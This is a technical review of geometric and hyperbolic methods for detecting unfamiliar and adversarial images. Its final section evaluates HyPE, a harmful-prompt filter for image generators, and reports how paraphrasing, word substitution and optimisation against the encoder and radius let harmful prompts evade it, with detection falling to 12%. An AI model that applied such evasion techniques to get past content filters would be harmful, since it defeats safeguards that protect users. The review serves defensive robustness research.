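The table compares four new images in an example network with three-dimensional features and two classes. Class A has training features (6, 1, 0.1), (6, −1, −0.1), (4, 1, −0.1) and (4, −1, 0.1), and class B has the same features with the first two coordinates swapped. The class means are (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), and the spread around them is 1 in the first two directions and 0.1 in the third. The neighbour distance uses k = 2 and unscaled vectors to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column is the hyperbolic distance from the centre after the exponential map, with c = 1.

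| Image | Features | Mahalanobis | Neighbour | Residual | Angle to nearest mean | Distance from centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | (5, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 11° | 10.2 |
| Between classes | (3, 3, 0) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 45° | 8.5 |
| Off the plane | (5, 0, 1) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 11° | 10.2 |
| Short vector | (1, 0, 0) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0° | 2.0 |

The residual detects only the third image, and the angle detects only the second. Distance from the centre detects only the fourth, because the training images' own distances range from 8.2 to 12.2. The Mahalanobis distance detects all three, but only because the example gives each class exactly the kind of spread the formula assumes.

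### Clipped and unclipped hybrids

Most hyperbolic studies keep an ordinary confidence score and change only the network. The simplest score is the highest softmax probability. Another is the energy score, log Σ_k exp(f_k), where f_k is the network's raw score for class k. Adding the same constant to every raw score changes the energy score but not the softmax probabilities.

Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested on six other image datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent, where lower is better.

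| Training data and score | Euclidean | Hybrid | Hybrid with clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 49.56 | 96.49 | 43.74 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 37.14 | 97.94 | 37.48 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 73.05 | 72.34 | 63.50 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 73.11 | 76.62 | 67.99 |

With the softmax score, the clipped hybrid's average FPR95 was lower than the Euclidean network's by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 on CIFAR-100. The whole CIFAR-10 gain came from two of the six test collections. FPR95 fell from 65.04% to 47.12% on Textures (close-up photographs of materials) and from 71.66% to 49.89% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On the other four, the clipped hybrid was 1.2 points worse on average. The CIFAR-100 version was also worse on one collection of cropped scenes, with an FPR95 of 51.08% against the Euclidean network's 43.46%.

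On CIFAR-10, the choice of score mattered more than the geometry. Switching from softmax to energy lowered the Euclidean network's false positive rate from 49.56% to 37.14%, slightly below the clipped hybrid's rate with either score. The switch also reversed the ranking on SVHN, where the Euclidean network accepted 49.04% of the house numbers and the clipped hybrid accepted 57.33%.

Without clipping, the CIFAR-10 hybrid accepted at least 91% of the images in every unfamiliar collection under the softmax score. Its average AUROC was 38.18%, so it was usually more confident about an unfamiliar image than about a familiar one. On CIFAR-100, the unclipped hybrid matched the Euclidean network's FPR95 but had a lower AUROC (77.22% against 82.74%). A hyperbolic output layer therefore doesn't improve detection by itself. As in the attack tests, clipping alone may account for the remaining gain.

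### Poincaré ResNet

Van Spengler and colleagues compared three kinds of network on Places365 (photographs of scenes), SVHN and Textures, using the energy score. For 32-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 averages 85.0% for the Euclidean network, 69.5% for a Euclidean network with a hyperbolic output layer, and 68.7% for the Poincaré ResNet. For CIFAR-100, the averages are 96.2%, 84.1% and 83.7%. At this depth, the hyperbolic output layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For the 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, however, making the remaining layers hyperbolic lowered FPR95 from 90.4% to 81.2%.

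The Euclidean baseline is very weak, however. These networks have only 8 to 32 channels per layer, and the 20-layer Euclidean network trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 43.7% on SVHN and 33.5% on Textures, both worse than guessing. The best Poincaré ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 still accepted 66.0% of SVHN images as in-distribution, while the larger Euclidean network of Guo and colleagues accepted 49.04% using the same score.

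The results have two smaller problems. For the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with a hyperbolic output layer, the published values of all three measures are the same for Places365 and Textures, probably because of a copying error. Poincaré ResNets also rely on test-batch statistics, so an image's score may partly depend on the other images in its batch. A detector that receives images one at a time could not use that information.

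### Balanced Hyperbolic Learning

The most extensive comparison comes from Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*. Their method, Balanced Hyperbolic Learning, fixes the position of every class before the network sees an image:

1. Take a tree of the classes and count the steps D(u, v) between every two nodes, including the broad categories.
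2. Get rough positions p for all nodes in a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball from an older method, Poincaré embeddings.
3. Move the positions to reduce the distortion, Σ |d(p_u, p_v) − D(u, v)| / D(u, v), where d is hyperbolic distance. (The published formula lacks the absolute value, without which the best solution would be to shrink every distance to zero.)
4. Gradually add a balancing term that penalises differences in distance from the centre between nodes on the same level of the tree.
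5. Freeze the positions and train an ordinary 34-layer network, followed by the exponential map, to place each image near its class. The score of class k is −10 · d(z, p_k).

CIFAR-100 comes with a tree of 20 categories, each containing five classes. Two classes are two steps apart if they share a category and four if they don't. Classes about 2.3 from the centre, in roughly perpendicular directions, are 3.9 apart in hyperbolic space but would be only 3.3 apart in flat space. Their distance from the centre would have to be 2 to match the tree, so even the hyperbolic positions only approximate it.

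The balancing term matters for unfamiliar images near the centre. If all 100 classes are equally far away, an image at the exact centre gets a probability of 0.01 for each. Suppose instead that one class belongs to a small branch and ends up at distance 1.8, while the other 99 are at 2.3. The factor of 10 then makes the closer class e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as each of the others. The same image gets a probability of 0.60 for that class, which would make it look fairly familiar.

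Kasarla and colleagues adapt existing scores. For the softmax and energy scores, they use negative distances as the logits. For nearest-neighbour detection and other methods that work on features, they found no clear benefit from the exponential map and used the flat features. Any improvement with these methods comes from what the network learned in training, since the score is not hyperbolic. They left out Mahalanobis scores because these assume flat features.

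### Results on near and far images

The evaluation covers 13 datasets and 13 scores and follows the protocol of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. "Far" datasets, such as handwritten digits, textures and scenes, look very different from the training images, while "near" datasets contain similar photographs of other classes. The Euclidean and hyperbolic networks have the same architecture and training data. The table shows the change from the first to the second for three of the scores. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

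| Score | CIFAR-100, far FPR95 | CIFAR-100, near AUROC | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, near AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 58.2 → 49.5 | 77.5 → 78.0 | 49.1 → 48.0 | 84.6 → 86.0 |
| Energy | 58.5 → 55.4 | 78.2 → 77.5 | 45.2 → 39.4 | 82.6 → 87.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.0 → 44.0 | 78.5 → 78.8 | 37.1 → 45.7 | 81.1 → 87.9 |

On CIFAR-100, FPR95 improved with all 13 scores and AUROC improved with 11. With the softmax score, average FPR95 over three training runs fell by 8.8 points, far more than the variation between runs. With the best score for each network, FPR95 fell less, from 47.95% to 44.00%.

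Results on near images were more mixed. On CIFAR-100, near AUROC rose with eight scores and fell with five, and the Euclidean network had the best single result, 79.08% against 78.84%. The ImageNet-100 results were more encouraging, with the best near AUROC rising from 84.56% to 87.86%. But the best FPR95 improved by only 0.6 points, and nearest-neighbour detection got clearly worse.

Three studies tested CIFAR-100 networks on the same far-OOD datasets, so their results are comparable. The figures are FPR95, given first for the Euclidean network and then for the hyperbolic one.

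| Unfamiliar images | Guo and colleagues, softmax | Van Spengler and colleagues, energy | Kasarla and colleagues, softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 84.6 → 53.1 | 98.8 → 83.0 | 46.0 → 27.7 |
| Textures | 83.7 → 64.9 | 96.0 → 84.2 | 61.3 → 53.7 |
| Places365 | 81.0 → 79.7 | 93.9 → 83.8 | 61.0 → 59.6 |

In every study, the gain is largest on house numbers (SVHN) and smallest on scenes, the collection most like ordinary photographs. Euclidean results on SVHN range from 46.0% to 98.8%. Network size, training and choice of score evidently matter more than geometry, so only comparisons within a study are informative.

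Two earlier hyperbolic methods did worse than a Euclidean network on this benchmark. Kasarla and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 58.24% for their Euclidean network, 65.38% for their own version of the clipped hybrid and 87.83% for a published Poincaré ResNet. The clipped hybrid's result casts doubt on the advantage originally reported for it. The Poincaré ResNet comparison is less informative because that network was not matched to the Euclidean one.

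Balanced Hyperbolic Learning was also compared with CIDER and PALM, a related method with six prototypes per class. All three used nearest-neighbour detection and a 128-dimensional projection layer. FPR95 was 43.24% for CIDER, 38.27% for PALM and 35.83% for Balanced Hyperbolic Learning, though PALM was slightly better on near out-of-distribution images. In the main experiment, the hyperbolic network's FPR95 was 44.00% with the same kind of score, so the change of set-up lowered it by about 8 points, more than three times the method's 2.4-point lead over PALM.

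Sensitivity to curvature is another reason for caution. FPR95 was 49.46% at c = 1, but 74.99% at c = 0.75 and 82.31% at c = 1.5, both far worse than the Euclidean network. Rescaling can make up for a change in curvature, so the optimum is probably this sharp because the other settings suit c = 1. A user with a new dataset might have to find suitable settings again.

### What the supplied tree contributes

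The Euclidean network in these comparisons is not given the class tree. Kasarla and colleagues tested part of the tree's effect by placing the classes in the hyperbolic ball without it, one along each coordinate axis. On CIFAR-100, this lowered FPR95 for four of five scores and raised AUROC for three. Adding the tree and then the balancing term improved the results further. The comparisons still lack a control in which a Euclidean network uses class positions from the same tree.

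How accurately the embeddings preserve the tree doesn't seem to matter much for detection. The older Poincaré embeddings distort the CIFAR-100 tree about 27 times as much as the balanced ones, but their AUROC was slightly higher (83.48% versus 82.43%) and their FPR95 was similar. Their classification accuracy was much lower, at 61.2% versus 73.4%.

The tree may help more when it includes the unfamiliar classes. In one experiment, Kasarla and colleagues trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and used images from the other half as the unfamiliar ones. AUROC rose from 77.83% to 82.55%. The hyperbolic network also assigned the unfamiliar images to more closely related classes, as expected, since its training used information about which classes are related.

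Sinha and colleagues come closer to providing the missing control. They add a term to the training loss that encourages the distances between the classes' average features to correlate with the distances between the classes in the tree. Earlier researchers had used Euclidean distances between the features, while their method, HypStructure, uses hyperbolic ones. The next table gives the average AUROC of three methods over several out-of-distribution datasets, all using the Mahalanobis score.

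| Training data | No tree | Tree, flat distances | Tree, hyperbolic distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.38% | 76.67% | 97.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.90% | 85.26% | 88.81% |
| ImageNet-100 | 92.46% | 91.33% | 93.83% |

Adding the tree lowered AUROC with flat distances and raised it with hyperbolic ones, which is the best evidence so far that geometry itself can help. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because HypStructure also uses the broad categories, which the original flat method leaves out, and pulls the root of the tree towards the centre. On CIFAR-100, most of its lead over the flat version comes from a single collection of scenes, where AUROC rose from 82.77% to 97.01%; its lead averages 0.9 points on the other four collections. HypStructure also beat CIDER on CIFAR-100 by 1.1 points.

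A theorem by Sinha and colleagues describes the features that such training should produce. Suppose CIFAR-100 features have length 1, and the similarity (dot product) between two classes is 0.8 if they share a category and 0.1 if they don't. The 100 × 100 similarity matrix then has one eigenvalue of 13.7, 19 of 3.7 and 80 of 0.2. CIFAR-100 has 20 categories, and the first 20 directions account for 84% of the sum of the eigenvalues. An unfamiliar image that fits none of the categories can stand out in these directions, and for SVHN they were the most informative ones for HypStructure. But the theorem can't explain why hyperbolic distances worked better, because it holds for any features with this tree structure, and the measured eigenvalues of the flat version showed the same drop after about the first 20.

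### Do unfamiliar images land near the centre?

The usual explanation for good results with hyperbolic networks is that unfamiliar images land near the centre of the ball. Geometry gives a reason to expect this of some images. For the CIFAR-100 classes at distance 2.3 from the centre, the point halfway between two classes in perpendicular directions is only 0.85 from the centre, compared with 1.63 in flat space. If the network places an image that resembles two unrelated classes halfway between them, the image will be well inside the ball.

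Near out-of-distribution images should stay farther from the centre. The point halfway between two classes of the same category, which are 2 apart, is still 1.85 from the centre, so a photograph of an unknown breed of dog might land among the known dogs, barely nearer the centre than they are. Kasarla and colleagues also predict that related unfamiliar images will lie between known classes and that unrelated ones will lie closer to the centre.

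Their measurements support the second half of that prediction. Most unfamiliar images were closer to the centre than most CIFAR-100 images, and a network with two-dimensional embeddings showed the same pattern. However, none of their 13 scores is the distance from the centre, so their tables do not show how well that distance would detect unfamiliar images.

Hong, Fang and colleagues (2022) used this distance as a score in *Curved Geometric Networks for Visual Anomaly Recognition*. They also tried networks that place features on a sphere, which discards the length of the feature vector, and a network that combines a flat and a spherical classifier. The table gives the average FPR95 over five out-of-distribution datasets for two architectures.

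| Network and training data | Flat, softmax | Sphere, largest cosine | Hyperbolic, distance from centre | Flat and sphere combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 36.9% | 37.8% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.7% | 69.4% | 43.0% | 52.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 41.9% | 43.7% | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 51.1% | 49.3% |

Distance from the centre did far better than softmax, but the two scores were tested on different networks. Its lead was much smaller over ODIN, a stronger version of the softmax score that slightly alters each input. When the hyperbolic and flat networks both used ODIN's input changes, the hyperbolic DenseNet on CIFAR-100 had an FPR95 of 40.9%, compared with 48.0% for the flat DenseNet, and the hyperbolic WideResNet had a slightly lower AUROC than the flat one.

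Distance from the centre again ranks images by the length of the flat feature vector, even though Hong and colleagues do not use the exponential map. They leave a vector unchanged if it fits inside the ball and otherwise shorten it to just inside the edge, so the ranking differs only in that all the shortened vectors tie.

Results from the combined network suggest that the length of the feature vector may be enough for detection. The network's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the softmax of the feature vector and the softmax of the same vector scaled to length 1. For a vector that points along the first of two coordinates, this divergence is 0 at length 1, 0.07 at length 2 and 0.28 at length 5. The score depends on both the vector's length and its direction, and uses no hyperbolic geometry. It matched the hyperbolic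 score on WideResNet and was worse on DenseNet. In a three-dimensional illustration by Hong and colleagues, unfamiliar images also lay closer to the centre than familiar ones in a flat network, though the two groups overlapped more than in the hyperbolic network.

Other results conflict with the hypothesis or need a different explanation. The unclipped CIFAR-10 hybrid of Guo and colleagues was more confident about unfamiliar images, but it should have been less confident if those images reliably landed near the centre. If most feature vectors in their clipped hybrid exceed the cap, clipping puts most images at the same distance from the centre, so its good results must come from the vectors' directions. HypStructure's detector appears to use features scaled to length 1, so distance from the centre can't explain its results either.

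The simplest direct test would be to score an ordinary network by the length of its feature vectors, using the same images and architecture as for the hyperbolic network, but none of these studies reports this test.

### Training on artificial outliers

A detector can also train on artificial outliers, points in feature space that stand in for unfamiliar images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes the approach of VOS, an earlier method. VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples from its tails, where the Mahalanobis distance is large. A small function φ turns the energy E of each point into a score, and training minimises

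−log σ(φ(E(z))) for real features and −log(1 − σ(φ(E(z)))) for artificial ones,

where σ converts the score into a probability that the point is familiar. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) drops the Gaussian assumption and generates points wherever training features are rare.

Neither method requires hyperbolic space, but both ideas would transfer to it. A hyperbolic version could put its outliers near the centre and between the branches of the class tree. The network would then learn to treat those regions as unfamiliar, so good results would no longer show that unfamiliar images land there without that training. A fair comparison would give a Euclidean network outliers based on the same tree.

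### OpenOOD and pretrained models

Kasarla and colleagues followed OpenOOD's protocol, but they trained their own 34-layer networks and used 100 ImageNet classes instead of all 1,000. Their results show how one architecture performs with and without the method, but not how the method ranks among OpenOOD's other entries. They also set the energy temperature to 10 for the hyperbolic network and 1 for the Euclidean one because these values worked best. If they chose the temperatures using the test collections, both energy results are somewhat optimistic.

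Large pretrained models are a harder baseline to beat. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* noted in 2023 that vision-language models, which include CLIP, detect unfamiliar images well without any training on the known classes. None of the hyperbolic studies compares its detector with one of these models. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, which probably include many of the classes treated as unfamiliar. A more informative test would freeze one pretrained encoder and train both a flat and a hyperbolic output layer on its features, using the same class tree for each.

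## Attacks on geometric detectors

The out-of-distribution benchmarks use images that were not altered to fool a detector. In practice, an attacker may try to hide an adversarial example from the detector or make an unfamiliar input look familiar. Geometric detectors have mostly failed against both kinds of attack when the attack took the detector into account, and some failed even when it did not.

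### Local intrinsic dimensionality

If data fill an m-dimensional surface evenly, the number of data points within a distance r of an input grows like r^m. The distances to an input's nearest neighbours therefore reveal how many dimensions the data seem to have around it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use this to detect adversarial examples. With r_i as the distance to the i-th of k nearest neighbours, they estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as

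LID = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(r_i / r_k) ].

Suppose an input's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives an estimated dimension of 1.7. If an attack moves the input 4 units at right angles to the surface containing these neighbours, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.7, and the estimate rises to 5.9. It rises because the neighbours are now all about equally far away, as they would be in a space of many dimensions.

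Ma and colleagues compute this estimate at every layer of a network, typically using 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 clean images. They then train a simple classifier to separate adversarial examples from clean and randomly noisy images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 82.4% for a one-step attack to 99.8% for one of the many-step attacks. A version trained only on one-step examples still reached 93.3% on the Carlini-Wagner attack.

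One adaptive attack on the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner attack. It failed on every CIFAR-10 image when the detector used all layers. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that the attack had no limit on the size of the change, so its failure shows only that the search got stuck. The gradient is calculated from the input's current neighbours, but the best route may lead to different ones.

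Athalye and colleagues bypassed the detector without repairing that attack. They generated high-confidence adversarial examples, which the network assigns to a wrong class by a wide margin, without taking the detector into account. The detector accepted 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 2% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 (about 4/255). Ma and colleagues had presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples and had left attack confidence for later work.

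High-confidence examples may succeed because they lie further past the class boundary. The usual Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across it, where an input's neighbours come from several classes and the estimated dimension is high. A more confident example probably lies deep among the training images of the wrong class, where its neighbours look normal. Consistent with this, an attack in *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) moved an image's features towards those of a clean image from another class and fooled the LID detector up to 72% of the time. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) also found LID ineffective against adversarial examples made for a different network.

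### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed using the Mahalanobis distance to detect both adversarial examples and unfamiliar images. This distance measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class mean, relative to the usual spread. Against fixed attacks, the Mahalanobis distance often does better than LID. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), its AUROC on Carlini-Wagner examples was 85.7% when the detector had not trained on that attack, compared with 68.8% for LID.

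The original paper included a white-box test that used "garbage images" optimised to have a small Mahalanobis distance. The objective did not require them to resemble photographs, so the test gives little evidence about how the detector handles small changes to real images. The paper also argued that an attacker would struggle to obtain the class means and covariance, because computing them requires information about the training data.

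An attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) casts doubt on that argument. It perturbs CIFAR-10 inputs by about 12 in ℓ₂ distance, 24 times the usual budget of 0.5. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of these inputs until the attack included a small penalty aimed at the detector. Detection then fell to 0%, while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The same inputs also evaded a second detector fitted to separate data, so the attacker needed to know only the type of detector. The result does not show how easily an attacker could evade the detector within the usual budget.

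*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still uses the detector as a baseline and repeats the original rationale that adversarial perturbations typically push images away from the data manifold.

### Ten earlier detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017) had tested ten other detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* before either of these appeared. They considered attackers who were unaware of the detector, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew the method but had to train their own copy. Attackers with full knowledge evaded all ten.

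One of these detectors used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which images vary most and least. On MNIST, adversarial examples had unusually large values in the directions of least variation, as expected if they lay off the data manifold. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which attacks change slightly. They found no such difference between adversarial and clean images on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attack that left an image's values in the directions of least variation unchanged evaded the detector.

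Another detector measured how densely training images of the predicted class surround an image in feature space. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples were in denser regions than the original images, so the detector failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it. On MNIST, it worked against such an attacker. An attacker who knew about it could still evade it, but the average ℓ₂ change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the change.

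The most resistant detector, which was not geometric, ran the network many times with randomly disabled units and rejected images whose predictions varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack left 60% of adversarial examples detectable because its loss was hard to optimise. An attack with a better loss, averaged over many random versions of the network, succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed an average ℓ₂ change of 1.1, about five times as much as without the detector. Carlini and Wagner describe this change as imperceptible, but it is more than twice the usual budget, so the detector might still have some value against attacks within that budget.

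### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Detection sounds easier than classification, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. Suppose a classifier can also reject inputs. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never needs to reject an attacked version x̂ of such an image:

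1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search must succeed, because x is close enough to x̂ and the system accepts it. If the search finds a different image x′, that image is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The original system accepts x′, so by assumption it labels x′ correctly. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2. It is in effect a projection defence that uses the set of accepted images in place of the data manifold.

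Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For most of them, he estimated the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. He then compared this figure with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the perturbation budget. The claims for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The LID results on MNIST implied at least 99% robust accuracy at an ℓ₂ budget of 2.1, where the best classifier reached 72%. The Mahalanobis results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 81% at an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. An accuracy of 81% would still be higher than that of every RobustBench entry, even though those entries are tested at the smaller budget of 8/255.

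The theorem does not prove that any of these detectors fails. For a neural network, the search in step 2 takes far too much computation, so a good detector could exist without any practical classifier of the same quality. Tramèr still doubts the claims, because the construction needs no extra training data and he argues that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. This is a judgement about current methods, and better ways of using computation could overturn it.

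The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε, although the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust. The best certified results Tramèr found on CIFAR-10 closely match this relationship, with 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255. Allowing a system to reject inputs therefore seems to roughly double the perturbation budget it can withstand.

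### Perturbed unfamiliar images

An attacker can also make an out-of-distribution detector classify unfamiliar images as familiar, or familiar ones as unfamiliar. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives an example with a large vision transformer and the Mahalanobis score. A small perturbation raised the score of a CIFAR-100 image from about 1,000, which is typical of familiar images, to about 2,800, well into the range of unfamiliar ones. A detector based on CLIP was even more vulnerable.

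Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, used PGD to attack the scores of many detectors directly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROC for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets. HAT is a variant of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on clean inputs. ALOE, from *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), also trains on attacked outliers.

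| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, softmax | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training, Mahalanobis | 77.1% | 42.9% | 52.7% | 23.2% |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
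| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The Mahalanobis detector had the best result without an attack and the worst, 0%, when the attack changed both sets of images. A result of 0% means that the attack completely reversed the ranking. Attacking both sets is a severe test because it moves their scores in opposite directions, but changing only the familiar images still lowered the detector's result to 13.6%, far worse than guessing.

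Some earlier defences seemed robust because they were tested with attacks on the wrong part of the system. One of them, OSAD, had a detection AUROC of 81.3% under an attack on the classifier's labels, but an attack on the detection score reduced the AUROC to 54.4%.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose ATD, which trains a network to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones. The features come from a network already trained with HAT. The unfamiliar examples are photographs of food and artificial features from a generator. During training, PGD attacks the real images of both kinds but not the artificial features. ATD had an AUROC of 69.3% under a 100-step attack on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while the best earlier defence had 41.5% under a 10-step attack. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ATD's AUROC fell from 87.7% to 55.3%, only slightly better than guessing.

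When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced ATD's robust features with features from an ordinary network, AUROC under attack on both sets fell to 2.9%. As with classifiers, the protection comes mainly from adversarial training. Attacks transferred from other detectors did much less damage to ATD than direct ones, which suggests that its gradients are useful to an attacker. However, the evaluation used only one random start for each image and no gradient-free attack.

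Work on robust detectors has continued. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) draws on stability theory, the study of whether a system returns to its resting state after a disturbance. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) uses smoothing.

Guo, Kasarla, Hong and their colleagues tested detection with hyperbolic image networks only on images that no attacker had altered, and the geometry gives little reason to expect protection against attacks. If the detection score is distance from the centre, an attacker can make an unfamiliar image pass as familiar by lengthening its Euclidean feature vector, and the gradient should point in the right direction, barring rounding errors. Feature clipping would not prevent this if the vector starts out shorter than the cap.

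### Detecting harmful prompts with hyperbolic distance

One hyperbolic detector has been tested against an attacker with full knowledge, though it screens text instead of images. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyPE, a detector meant to stop image generators and search systems from acting on requests for sexual or violent images. HyPE passes each prompt through HySAC, an existing model that embeds text in the Lorentz model of hyperbolic space, and flags the prompt if its embedding is further than a radius R from the origin. Image detectors do the opposite, treating inputs that embed near the origin as unfamiliar.

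HyPE learns only the number R, from harmless prompts at distances d_i, by minimising

½R² + (1/(nν)) · Σᵢ max(0, d_i − R).

Here n is the number of prompts and ν is a parameter set to 0.0325. At the minimum, the share of harmless training prompts outside the radius is νR, so a radius of 1 would leave 3.25% of them outside. A larger ν gives a smaller radius and more false alarms.

On the ViSU collection, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar meaning, HyPE had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for the best of five other detectors. It led by less on a second collection, 0.95 to 0.92, and tied with another detector at 0.78 on a third. It wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary photo captions, but it missed a third of the harmful prompts in the I2P* collection.

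Hyperbolic distance may explain little of this success, since a threshold on the length of the flat feature vector would flag the same prompts. HySAC was also trained on pairs of safe and unsafe examples, so the system's training data included harmful content even though HyPE's radius comes only from harmless prompts.

Maljkovic and colleagues compare HyPE with a Euclidean version that uses CLIP, but the comparison changes the encoder and its training along with the geometry. A fairer control would train a Euclidean encoder on the same safe and unsafe pairs. The published precision of 0.08 for the CLIP version must be a mistake, because it is incompatible with the stated recall of 0.96 and F1 score of 0.66. A precision of about 0.50 would fit those figures and mean that the CLIP version flagged nearly everything.

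The attacks used information about HyPE to different degrees. The second row of the table uses prompts from the MMA collection, and the other rows use prompts from ViSU.

| Attack | Information used | Harmful prompts detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word substitutions that pass a simple word filter | None about HyPE | 67% |
| Prompts optimised to match a harmful embedding | The text encoder | 93% |
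| Paraphrasing, at two strengths | HyPE's decisions | 67% and 58% |
| Prompts optimised against the whole detector | The encoder and the radius | 99% to 12% |

In the last attack, a weight between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the search favours evasion over similarity to the harmful prompt. HyPE detected 97% of the prompts at a weight of 0.1, 80% at 0.3, 35% at 0.5 and 12% at 1.

Maljkovic and colleagues still conclude that HyPE is robust, because the prompts that evade it lose most of their harmful meaning. If so, the low detection rates matter little. But their evidence consists of selected prompts and images, and they do not report how many undetected prompts still produce harmful images. An attacker could also generate many candidates and keep the few that remain harmful. To settle the question, researchers would need to run every undetected prompt through the image generator and count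 the harmful results.

The companion system, HyPS, tries to clean the prompts that HyPE flags. It uses gradients to find the words that contributed most to the decision, then deletes them or replaces them with antonyms or with safe words chosen by a language model. After deletion, HyPE accepted 85% of the prompts. After replacement, it accepted 65%, but the prompts kept more of their original meaning.

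The results were less reassuring in a test of image search with 3,702 unsafe captions. The top result was never safe before cleaning, and it was safe only about 49% of the time after cleaning with each of the three methods. HyPS cleans only the prompts that HyPE flags, so a harmful prompt that evades HyPE reaches the image generator unchanged.
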